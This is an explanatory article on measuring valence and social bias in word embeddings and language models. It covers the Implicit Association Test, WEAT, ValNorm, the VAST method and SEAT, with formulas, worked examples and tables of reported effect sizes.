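# The Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST) and the measurement of bias in contextual language models

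## Valence, word vectors and the association tests that came first

The Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST) measures how well the word vectors inside a language model agree with human judgements of pleasantness. A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word. Language models learn these numbers from very large amounts of text, and the numbers come to reflect which words tend to appear near the word, including whether people tend to write about the thing it names in pleasant or unpleasant terms. The larger question is whether a model places some groups of people nearer to pleasant words than others, and whether anyone can measure this reliably. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) built VAST because existing tests of word vectors suited older systems, in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears.

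The VAST score measures how well the pleasantness of words, as computed from a model's vectors, correlates with human ratings of their pleasantness. An association test run on the same vectors measures bias, for example whether European-American first names lie nearer to pleasant words than African-American first names do. A high VAST score is not evidence of fairness, because vectors that closely follow human usage may follow human prejudice just as closely. A low score is a reason to distrust any bias result that comes from those vectors.

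### Valence and the Implicit Association Test

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word or thing. "Vacation" has high valence and "vomit" has low. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on dozens of such scales overlapped so much that three dimensions captured most of them: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later psychologists mostly call these valence, dominance and arousal. Osgood considered evaluation the strongest of the three.

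Recent work on language models supports his finding. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with the positions of the same words on the same scales in the input vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the survey and in all three sizes of the model, the main axis of variation ran from bad to good. The second axis matched less well, since it was roughly potency in the survey but closer to vividness in the models, running from "plain" to "spicy". Valence is therefore the dimension that matches best between people and models, which is a practical reason for building a test on it.

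Psychologists also use valence to study attitudes that people may not want to report. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the best-known instrument, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which participants sort words as fast as possible. In the version with flowers and insects, participants first learn to press one key for flower names and another for insect names, then one key for pleasant words and another for unpleasant words. The next task combines the two, so that flowers and pleasant words share one key while insects and unpleasant words share the other. Finally, the flower and insect keys swap, so "rose" needs the same key as "poison", and most people slow down. Researchers measure association by the difference in response time between the two combined tasks.

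The flower and insect test, taken by 32 students, gave an effect size (*d*) of 1.35. An effect size is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Greenwald and his co-authors regarded the result as a near-universal preference of no social concern. In their third experiment, which used first names, White students who described themselves as unprejudiced sorted faster when names typical of White Americans shared a key with pleasant words than when names typical of Black Americans did.

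Researchers still dispute what such results imply about conduct. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) is a joint study of 2,114 White Americans by researchers on opposing sides. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% more. Both camps mostly agree that the IAT is too noisy to judge individuals, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy*. That weakness matters less for the later tests on word vectors, which have no individual test-takers and borrow the IAT's word lists and its logic of paired comparison.

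### Word vectors and the angle between them

Word vectors, or embeddings, can be static or contextual. A static embedding, such as GloVe or word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The GloVe vectors most relevant here come from counts of which words occur within ten words of each other in 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. GloVe compresses these counts into 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. No single number has a plain meaning, but the vectors are useful when compared with each other, because words that occur in similar surroundings have vectors that point in similar directions.

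A static embedding gives each word only one vector, so it lumps together "Will" the man's name and "will" the common verb. Language models avoid this with contextual embeddings. A model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, starts with a fixed input vector for each word or word fragment and passes it through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer changes the vector by mixing in information from the surrounding words (in GPT-2, only the preceding words), so "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". Layer 0 is the input vector, and the top layer is the one nearest the output, where the model predicts the next word. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers above the input, so each word in a sentence has 13 different vectors, each made up of 768 numbers.

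The tests described below compare vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\vec a,\vec b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their products add up to 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or .96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, even if one is longer, and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) point out in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that cosine is a dependable guide to meaning only if the vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions, and that in many language models they crowd into a narrow range, a condition known as anisotropy.

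### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, moved the IAT from keyboards to vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. It needs four lists of words. Two are target lists, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects. The other two are attribute lists, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For a single word *w*, the association is the difference between its average cosine with each attribute list:

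$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

If *A* holds the pleasant words, a positive value means that *w* lies nearer to them. The effect size then compares the two target lists:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma_{X\cup Y}}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average associations of the words in each target list, and $\sigma_{X\cup Y}$ is the standard deviation of the associations over both lists together.

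The *p*-value comes from a permutation test, which pools all the target words, splits them into two equal halves, and calculates the difference between the halves' sums of *s* values. This is repeated for every possible split or for a large random sample of them. The *p*-value is the share of splits in which the difference is larger than the one between the real lists. A computer can check all 12,870 splits of two eight-word lists, but two 25-word lists allow more than a hundred trillion, so in practice a random sample is used.

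WEAT compares groups of words. To score one word at a time, Caliskan and her colleagues devised a companion test, which they called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test and which later authors call the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT:

$$d(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\vec w,\vec x)}$$

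Suppose a word has cosines of .60 and .50 with two pleasant words, and .20 and .10 with two unpleasant ones. The means are .55 and .15, and the difference is .40. The mean of all four cosines is .35, and their deviations from it are .25, .15, −.15 and −.25. The squared deviations sum to .17. Dividing by three (one less than the number of values, as for a sample standard deviation) and taking the square root gives .238, so *d* is .40/.238, or about 1.68. Dividing by four instead would give 1.94, because small choices like this affect the result when the lists are very short.

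The divisor in *d* is calculated from all the cosines, so it includes the gap between the two groups as well as the scatter within them, which limits how large *d* can be. With lists of equal size, *d* can never exceed 2. With only four words and the sample standard deviation, the limit is about 1.73, so the example's 1.68 is close to the maximum. The limit of 2 also applies to WEAT. The conventional labels of small, medium and large belong to a version of *d* that divides by the scatter within groups and has no upper limit. A WEAT effect of 1.5 would be about 2.3 on that scale.

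The effect size *d* also does not measure the absolute size of a difference. If the four cosines were .996, .995, .992 and .991, the gap between the means would be .004, a hundredth of what it was, but *d* would still be 1.68. A large *d* means that the two groups of words separate cleanly, which they can do even when they are very close together.

The attribute words came directly from the IAT, for which Greenwald and colleagues had picked 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from a 1986 set of ratings by college students. The pleasant list contains "caress", "freedom", "rainbow" and "diploma", and the unpleasant list has "filth", "murder", "divorce" and "jail". These words, called polar words, serve as the fixed ends of the pleasantness scale in ValNorm and VAST. The unpleasant list varies slightly between tests, with "agony" and "prison" in the tests on flowers and weapons replaced by "bomb"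 and "evil" in the tests on names. "Bomb" is also one of the weapons, so including it in the unpleasant list would have spoiled that comparison. Some tests instead use lists of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words from a later psychological study.

### What the 2017 tests found

Caliskan and her co-authors ran ten tests that have since become the standard set. Six use pleasant and unpleasant words, and four of those six concern social groups, with three comparing names by race and one by age. The remaining four of the ten use other attributes, such as career versus family, so they measure stereotypes but not pleasantness.

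| Test | Targets compared | Attributes | Pleasant/unpleasant? | Social group in a pleasantness test | *d*, GloVe | *d*, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 each) | Yes | – | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| 2 | Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 each) | Yes | – | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 3 | European-American, African-American names (IAT list) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 each) | Yes | Race | 1.41 | 0.58 |
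| 4 | European-American, African-American names (résumé study) | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 each) | Yes | Race | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 5 | Same names as test 4 | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 each) | Yes | Race | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Male, female names | Career, family | No | – | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 | Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | No | – | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 8 | Science, arts | Male, female terms | No | – | 1.24 | 1.24 |
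| 9 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | No | – | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 10 | Young people's, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 each) | Yes | Age | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Every test on the GloVe vectors showed a large effect in the same direction that psychologists had found in people. The names in tests 4 and 5 come from a field experiment in which two economists sent employers almost 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and the GloVe vectors for those names were also closer to the pleasant words.

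The companion test may have given the study's most persuasive result, because the researchers could check it against data from outside language. They scored 50 occupations by how much more strongly each was associated with female words than with male words. These scores had a correlation of .90 with the actual percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. For names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with that name was .84. Word vectors therefore pick up accurate information about the world in the same way they pick up prejudice, and the test alone cannot separate the two.

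Caliskan and her colleagues repeated all ten tests on word2vec vectors from a Google News corpus (last column of the table). They reported large and significant effects in every test but one, but by the usual convention .58 and .72 are medium effects, and the age effect vanished. The tests on social groups, which people care about most, depended most on the choice of vectors. All four pleasantness tests on these groups showed smaller effects with word2vec than with GloVe, while the two on flowers and weapons showed slightly larger ones. This must be partly because names are rare words and the news corpus was much smaller, which makes their vectors noisier.

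The measure itself has also drawn objections. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and for that reason *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating its results cautiously. WEAT can also agree with the IAT on the direction of a bias but not on its size. Caliskan and her co-authors warned against comparing their numbers with human ones, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (2023), Bhatia and Walasek instead tested whether, across 95 IATs, pairs of concepts with larger WEAT differences also have larger average IAT differences. The IATs covered pairs such as dogs and cats or astrology and science, and had about 200,000 complete responses. The original WEAT explained 13% of the variation between the IATs.

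The choice of polar words affected that figure substantially. When Bhatia and Walasek replaced the IAT's list with the ten most pleasant and ten most unpleasant words from a large set of human ratings, WEAT did poorly. When they split the full set of rated words into a pleasant half and an unpleasant half, it explained 20%. They also trained a regression model to predict human valence ratings from word vectors, and it reached 26%, double the original. All of these figures are modest, but word vectors do hold some of the evaluative associations that people show under time pressure, and a list of 50 polar words is not the best way to measure them.

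The method has continued to spread despite these doubts. Ono and colleagues list variants for sentences, images, speech and generated video, and applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and two hundred years of printed text.

### ValNorm: checking the measure against human ratings

If a WEAT on names yields a *d* of 1.41, there is no independent measure of the vectors' bias to compare it with. For ordinary words, however, psychologists have asked people how pleasant they find them. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2021) used those ratings in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* to test whether the method measures pleasantness at all.

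Their procedure, ValNorm, starts from a valence lexicon, a list of words with average human pleasantness ratings. It computes the SC-WEAT effect size for each word in the lexicon, using the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant polar words as attributes. The ValNorm score is the Pearson correlation between these effect sizes and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Toney-Wails and Caliskan also gave SC-WEAT a permutation test, which shuffles the polar words between the pleasant and unpleasant lists because a single target word leaves nothing else to shuffle.

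The valence ratings come from three English lexicons. The smallest, by Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji, has 399 words that college students rated in the 1980s. The Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) has 1,034 words, and the lexicon of Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert has 13,915, rated by 1,827 online workers. For the 381 words that appear in all three, the ratings correlate at .97 or higher, even though different people rated them in different decades. This stability makes the ratings a good benchmark.

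On seven sets of English static embeddings, ValNorm with the Bellezza lexicon gave correlations between .82 and .88. These were higher than the same embeddings' scores on six older quality checks, most of which compare the cosine similarity of two word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are. Beyond a certain point, the amount of training text made little difference. Halving a corpus of 89 million lines of film subtitles lowered the correlation by about .01.

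Some of the .88 correlation comes from the choice of words. The Bellezza list consists mostly of very pleasant and very unpleasant words, and a high correlation is easier to get when few words fall in the middle of the scale. The polar words also came from the same 1986 ratings, and ValNorm's published steps don't include removing them from the lexicon before scoring. A polar word that stays in has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself, which pulls its score in the right direction. That is only one of the 25 cosines in a mean, so the effect is small, and ValNorm also did well with the larger lexicons. These concerns don't justify dismissing the result, but they are a reason not to read .88 as the accuracy to expect for an arbitrary word.

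One of the seven sets, ConceptNet Numberbatch, scored .86 even though its makers had deliberately reduced ethnic, religious and gender prejudice in it. So vectors can lose some of their social bias and keep nearly all their agreement with human ratings of ordinary words, which is good evidence that the two measurements are separate.

Toney-Wails and Caliskan then applied ValNorm to other languages. Native speakers checked the translations of the polar words, and the ratings came from speakers of each language. The correlations were .87 for English, .85 for Chinese and Portuguese, .83 for Spanish, .80 for German, .79 for Polish and .73 for Turkish. They also tested embeddings of English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990, where the correlations stayed between .75 and .82. No pleasantness ratings exist from 1800, so they compared these embeddings with the judgements of students in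 the 1980s. The steady correlations mean that the words those students found pleasant already appeared in pleasant contexts in print nearly two centuries earlier.

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) support the finding across languages with another method in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They aligned English, Polish and French static embeddings using translated word pairs, then used human ratings to find the direction in which valence increases in each language. The English and Polish directions were close, with a cosine between .87 and .89. The French direction was less similar, with cosines of .69 to .80 with English and .64 to .75 with Polish. Some of this gap may be noise, because the French lexicon had only about a thousand words, against more than 13,000 in English. Valence still looked mostly shared, while arousal and dominance showed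 clearer differences between cultures.

Toney-Wails and Caliskan contrast this stability with their finding that social biases vary. Across the seven languages, the WEAT effect sizes had a variance of .13 for flowers and insects and .09 for instruments and weapons, but .45 for the association of men with science and women with the arts. The contrast is real, but the evidence for it is more limited than their wording suggests. Only one of the three tests concerns social groups, and it measures a gender stereotype rather than pleasantness. They did not run the race and age tests in the seven languages, and they could not run any WEAT on the historical vectors, which lacked most of the necessary words. There is therefore evidence that valence was stable over the two centuries, but no matching evidence about social bias.

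Grammar accounts for some of the variation too. In Polish, the gender and science test came out opposite to the stereotype that psychologists find in people, and most of the Polish science words are grammatically feminine nouns. After the researchers removed the direction of grammatical gender from the vectors, the result moved back towards the stereotype. An association test will pick up any regularity that separates its word lists, and in this case it picked up the grammatical gender of Polish nouns rather than Polish attitudes.

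ValNorm requires a single vector for each word. GPT-2 produces thirteen for every sentence in which the word appears, so applying ValNorm to a language model requires first choosing a sentence and a layer.

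## How VAST turns a model's word vectors into a score

Wolfe and Caliskan placed each word in several kinds of sentence and scored every layer, rather than choosing one sentence and one layer. They treated the differences between the scores as findings about the model. Wolfe first set out the method, as the Valence-Aware Semantics Test, in a thesis at George Washington University.

Researchers evaluate word vectors in two ways. An extrinsic evaluation uses the vectors in a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and counts the errors. An intrinsic evaluation compares the geometry of the vectors with human judgements. According to Wolfe and Caliskan, nobody had built an intrinsic evaluation for contextual embeddings as of 2022. Researchers instead used word-similarity tests made for static embeddings, and GPT-2 did badly on them even though it performed well on practical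 tasks. Either GPT-2's vectors held little word meaning or the tests failed to detect it. Wolfe and Caliskan focused on GPT-2 because of this discrepancy. It was also the most recent model of its kind that OpenAI had made openly available at the time.

Valence has some practical advantages over similarity. An experimenter can write a pleasant or unpleasant sentence that matches or opposes the valence of a word in it, but there is no obvious way to write a sentence that is "similar" to a pair of words. Human valence ratings also exist for thousands of words, including uncommon ones.

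Arousal would have been a poorer choice than valence. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs (2026)* compared positions read from a newer model's internal vectors with human ratings of 44,728 words. The correlation peaked at .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

### The five steps

1. Choose a kind of sentence (random, bleached, aligned or misaligned), a way to represent words that the model splits into pieces, a language model, a language and a valence lexicon.
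2. Put every word in the lexicon into a sentence of the chosen kind, run the sentence through the model, and record the word's vector at every layer.
3. Compute each word's SC-WEAT effect size at every layer, using the polar words' vectors from the same layer and the same kind of sentence.
4. For each layer, calculate the Pearson correlation between these effect sizes and the human ratings. This is the layer's VAST score.
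5. Repeat with other kinds of sentence and other ways of representing split words, and compare the scores.

With GPT-2, the Bellezza lexicon and the bleached sentence "This is WORD", step 2 requires 399 sentences. Each word has 13 vectors, so step 3 yields 5,187 effect sizes, each summarising 50 cosines. Step 4 reduces these effect sizes to 13 scores.

The vectors for the polar words have to come from the same layer as the vector for the word being scored, because each layer moves and stretches the vectors. A cosine between a layer 2 vector and a layer 11 vector would reflect those changes as well as any difference in meaning. The polar words normally also get the same kind of sentence as the scored word. In the misaligned setting, however, they keep sentences that match their own valence, so that the ends of the scale stay in place.

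The repetition in step 5 is the main addition to ValNorm, and it helps diagnose low scores. GPT-2's top layer scored low with every kind of sentence, so the surrounding words could not be the whole explanation, and Wolfe and Caliskan looked for a fault in the geometry of the vectors. But four kinds of sentence, three lexica and 13 layers make 156 scores for one model, before any variation in how to represent split words, and picking the best of them will tend to overstate the model's performance a little.

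### A worked example

Suppose a lexicon has only five words, with the human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. All the values in this example are invented. The Pearson correlation between the ratings *h* and the effect sizes *d* is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar d$ are the two averages, here 3.0 and 0.2.

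| Word | Human rating *h* | SC-WEAT *d* | *h* minus average | *d* minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 |
| picnic | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| engine | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| mud | 2.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 |
| corpse | 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 2.10 |

The products add up to 4.30. The squared deviations add up to 6.50 for the ratings and 3.66 for the effect sizes. The VAST score is therefore 4.30 / √(6.50 × 3.66), or .88.

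The score is high even though the model ranks "engine" above "picnic", because "kitten" and "corpse" contribute 3.90 of the 4.30. The same model's correlation on the other three words is only .57.

Adding 1 to every effect size would leave the score at .88, because a correlation depends on how the effect sizes compare with one another. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model's vectors are all too close to the pleasant words.

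### Why the choice of lexicon changes the score

Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986) created the Bellezza lexicon in *Words high and low in pleasantness* because earlier lists had too few strongly pleasant and unpleasant words. They began with 1,545 words that they expected most people to find pleasant or unpleasant, and had groups of 26 to 33 students rate them. They kept the 129 words with an average rating above 4.25 and the 145 with an average below 2.00. They then added 125 nouns from an earlier study so that later raters would not assume that every word had to be pleasant or unpleasant.

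Another 76 students rated the final 399 words on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). They were asked to report how each word made them feel, rather than how they thought people in general would rate it. The men's and women's average ratings correlated at .99, although the women used the ends of the scale more.

| Lexicon | Words | Scale | Share of the list taken up by the 50 polar words |
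|---|---|---|---|
| Bellezza | 399 | 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant) | 12.5% |
| ANEW | 1,034 | 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy) | 4.8% |
| Warriner | 13,915 | 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy) | 0.4% |

The word lists' different rating scales don't affect the scores, because a Pearson correlation doesn't depend on units, but their different mixes of words do. The best explanation for Bellezza giving the highest scores is that it has many words with extreme ratings. Toney-Wails and Caliskan also pointed to its small size, but a short list makes a correlation less certain, and there is no general reason it would make the correlation higher.

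If one lexicon's ratings are spread twice as widely as another's, and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of .60 on the narrower list becomes .83 on the wider one. A Bellezza score and a Warriner score are therefore not comparable, even for the same vectors. The Bellezza list is also small, which makes its scores less certain. If its 399 words were a random sample, a score of .76 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly .72 to .80.

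### Polar words inside the lexica

The polar words, which came from the Bellezza ratings, are also among the words that VAST scores. Four of them ("cheer", "love", "ugly" and "vomit") appear in the sample of 36 words that Bellezza and colleagues printed with their article. All 50 polar words should also be in the two larger lexica, because Toney-Wails and Caliskan list the 18 Bellezza words that are missing from at least one of those lexica, and none of the 18 is a polar word. None of the five steps of VAST removes the polar words.

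In the bleached setting, a polar word always has a cosine of 1 with itself, because both copies come from the same sentence. This does not always raise the score, but it can produce one in a layer with no trace of valence. If the other 49 cosines are all equal, the single 1 gives an effect size of √50/25, or about .28, with the correct sign. The polar words would then create a weak, spurious positive correlation.

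In a layer that does separate pleasant from unpleasant words, the same cosine of 1 is an outlier that enlarges the standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose "love" has an average cosine of .35 with the other pleasant words and .20 with the unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of .10 within each group. Its effect size is about 1.2 without the self-match and about 1.1 with it. The self-match can therefore move a well-placed word's score slightly towards zero, so it is unlikely to explain the high Bellezza scores.

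The overlap probably helps more in another way, because the polar words are among the most clearly pleasant and unpleasant words in the list. Rescoring without them would show how much they add. On 5,494 words from the Warriner lexicon that GPT-2 does not split, Wolfe and Caliskan found a score of .70 at layer 0. Polar words can make up less than 1% of that set, so the agreement with human ratings does not depend on them.

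### What the score means

A high VAST score shows that SC-WEAT, applied to one layer's vectors, ranks ordinary words by pleasantness in roughly the same order as people do. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the effect sizes account for. In the bleached setting, GPT-2's top layer scored .32, which accounts for 10% of the variation. GPT-2's best bleached result was .87, at layer 8 after a geometric correction, which accounts for 76%. Even at .87, the typical error in predicting a single word's rating is about half the standard deviation of the ratings. Averaging over many words reduces this error, provided the individual errors are not all in the same direction.

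Mid-range VAST scores need careful interpretation because pleasantness correlates with other properties of words. Bellezza and colleagues found a correlation of .46 between pleasantness and familiarity across the 399 words. An effect size that tracked only a word's familiarity could therefore produce a VAST score of .46, but not one near .87.

A low VAST score may mean that the vectors hold little information about valence, or that they hold it in a form that cosine similarity does not pick up. It is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report results from a newer model that illustrate the problem with a different measure. They prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to rate the Bellezza words from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of .89 with the human ratings. Their own measure, which uses the probabilities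 that the same model assigns to the polar words as continuations of a prompt, reached .70, so the model could evidently produce better valence judgements than the measure recovered from it.

A high VAST score is not evidence of fairness. It also doesn't show that the method measures the valence of a name like "Latoya" as accurately as that of a word like "rainbow", because the lexica consist mainly of ordinary vocabulary.

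As the worked example showed, the score also doesn't test whether an effect size of zero corresponds to neutral valence. This matters a good deal when someone calls a single group's word "unpleasant" because its effect size is below zero. It has little effect on a WEAT, which compares two groups, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out.

### Checking VAST against word-similarity tests

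If VAST picks out vectors that represent word meaning well, those vectors should also do well on tests unrelated to pleasantness. Wolfe and Caliskan checked this with four word-similarity tests. They scored the tests with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the human ratings and the cosines.

WordSim-353 (353 word pairs), MEN (3,000 pairs) and Stanford Rare Words (2,034 pairs of uncommon words) measure relatedness, by which "coffee" and "cup" would count as close. SimLex-999 (999 pairs) measures similarity in a stricter sense, by which the two words are quite different.

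Wolfe and Caliskan took GPT-2's layer 8 vectors from the bleached sentence, subtracted the average vector and removed the two directions of greatest variation. The previous best results for GPT-2 came from Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), who pooled each word's contextual vectors into one fixed vector.

| Test | Previous best for GPT-2 | VAST-selected vectors |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | .64 | .66 |
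| SimLex-999 | .45 | .50 |

They also report improvements on MEN and Rare Words in a bar chart. These 2022 results are for a model from 2019, so they are evidence about whether VAST finds good vectors, not about how well current models represent words.

The gain on WordSim-353 is too small to be strong evidence. With 353 pairs, the standard error of a correlation of .66 is about .03, which is more than the improvement, although the difference between two methods tested on the same pairs is somewhat more precise because their errors tend to be correlated. The gain on SimLex-999 is larger and rests on more pairs. Both results are interesting because VAST had identified layer 8 from valence alone, and the layer then did well on a different kind of judgement. Using this layer also required only one short sentence per word, which takes much less computation than pooling.

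The published comparison does not show how much of the gain is due to VAST, because it does not separate the effects of three changes. The new vectors come from a different layer, the words are placed in a different sentence, and the two directions are removed. Earlier researchers had already found that removing such directions improves static embeddings on similarity tests. The comparison is also weak evidence about names, because GPT-2 keeps more than 90% of the words in WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 whole but splits many less common words into pieces.

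Hodel and colleagues have since tested the same small GPT-2 with their probability measure. On WordSim-353 it scored .57 with their prompt for single words and .74 with their prompt for longer phrases. The .74 is well above VAST's .66, but they had refined both prompts on GPT-2 using data that included WordSim-353. On the Bellezza lexicon, they compare their scores of .79 and .85 with VAST's corrected score of .76 for GPT-2's top layer. VAST's corrected score for layer 8 is .87, which is higher than both of theirs.

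## How the surrounding sentence changes the measurement

A WEAT on a static embedding gives the same effect size every time. A language model's vectors for "woman" or "Jamal" depend on the sentence, so the tester has to supply sentences, and the choice of sentences can change the result.

A word's vector differs a great deal from one sentence to another. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined GPT-2, ELMo and BERT, the last two of which use the words on both sides of a word to form its vector. In every layer of all three models, one fixed vector could explain at most 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average.

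The number of possible results also grows quickly. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, give the example of a WEAT with four lists of five words, where each word appears in only two sentences. Each of the 20 words can then take either of two vectors, so a single test has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible effect sizes.

### Neutral sentences

One approach is to put every word into a sentence that adds almost no meaning of its own. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this in the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The test inserts the words from the WEAT lists into "bleached" templates such as "This is WORD", "WORD is here" and "WORD are things", then runs the WEAT on the vectors of the whole sentences. The race test, for example, compares "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here" with "There is love" and "They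 are evil".

May and colleagues obtained sentence vectors differently for each model. For GPT, OpenAI's 2018 predecessor to GPT-2, they used the vector of the last token. For BERT they used the vector of a special marker that opens every input, and for ELMo they averaged the vectors of all the tokens.

On the flowers and insects test, the effect size for single words was .22 in BERT, .20 in GPT and −.03 in ELMo, none of them significant. In the bleached sentence templates it rose to .62, .81 and .42, all significant. These values are still far below GloVe's 1.50, so the newer models seemed to encode less of a preference that almost everyone shares. Either they had not learned it, which is hard to believe, or the test failed to detect it.

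Templates can change a result even when a model does not contextualise. May and colleagues also represented each sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors. The flower effect rose only from 1.50 to 1.56, but the race effect fell from 1.41 to .52. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every sentence, so only the added template words can account for the fall.

Results also differed between tests that one would expect to agree. Tests 7 and 8 of the standard set measure whether male terms lie nearer to mathematics and science, respectively, than to the arts. In BERT the *p*-values were .00001 for mathematics and .14 for science, while in GPT they were .89 and .0001. ELMo's three race tests gave 1, .97 and .0001. The permutation test is one-sided, so a *p*-value near 1 means that the effect points away from the stereotype. ELMo therefore showed the supposed racial bias with one set of names and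 attribute words and the reverse with another.

May and colleagues offered two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning than they had intended, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. They also warned that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model is free of it. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) object to the inputs, because models learn from meaningful sentences and "WORD are things" is not much like the text in which these words appeared during training.

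The templates also create a statistical problem, because each word appears in several of them and the permutation test treats "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as separate items although they share a name. This makes small effects more likely to reach significance. In the GloVe vectors, the association of men's names with competence fell from 1.62 for single words to .79 in the bleached sentences, yet only the sentence result remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

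### The vector of the sentence or the vector of the word

A sentence vector mixes the word of interest with the rest of the sentence. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept SEAT's templates but used the vector of the word of interest, as VAST later did. For "This is Katie", they used the vector at "Katie".

Across six versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, they counted 93 cases in which a test found a significant effect with at least one of the two vectors. The effect was significant with only the word's vector in 34 cases, with only the sentence vector in 24, and with both in 35. This count exaggerates the disagreement a little, because *p*-values of .009 and .011 fall on different sides of the threshold. But many of the effect sizes differed widely, as in the race test with the IAT names.

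| Model | Study | Name alone | Whole sentence | Name's own vector in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | May and colleagues | −0.40 | −0.38 | – |
| ELMo | Tan and Celis | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| GPT | May and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.19 | – |
| GPT | Tan and Celis | −1.06 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| BERT (large) | May and colleagues | −0.11 | 0.05 | – |
| BERT (large) | Tan and Celis | 0.63 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

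GPT shows a large effect opposite to the stereotype when given the name alone, but a large effect consistent with the stereotype when the same name appears in a neutral sentence. BERT shows almost no bias in the name's vector but a large bias in the sentence vector.

The table also shows that the two studies disagree on GPT and BERT, even where they ran the same test on the same kind of vector. For BERT's sentence vector, one study reports .05 and the other 1.04. Tan and Celis built on the SEAT code, and the ELMo figures match almost exactly, so the word lists and the formula are probably the same. The most likely cause is a difference in how each study loaded or prepared the newer models. This is worrying because someone who read only one of the studies would have no reason to suspect a problem.

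Tan and Celis remark that none of their negative effects reached significance. But they used a one-sided test, so no negative effect could have been significant, however large. Their result is therefore not evidence that anti-stereotypical associations are absent.

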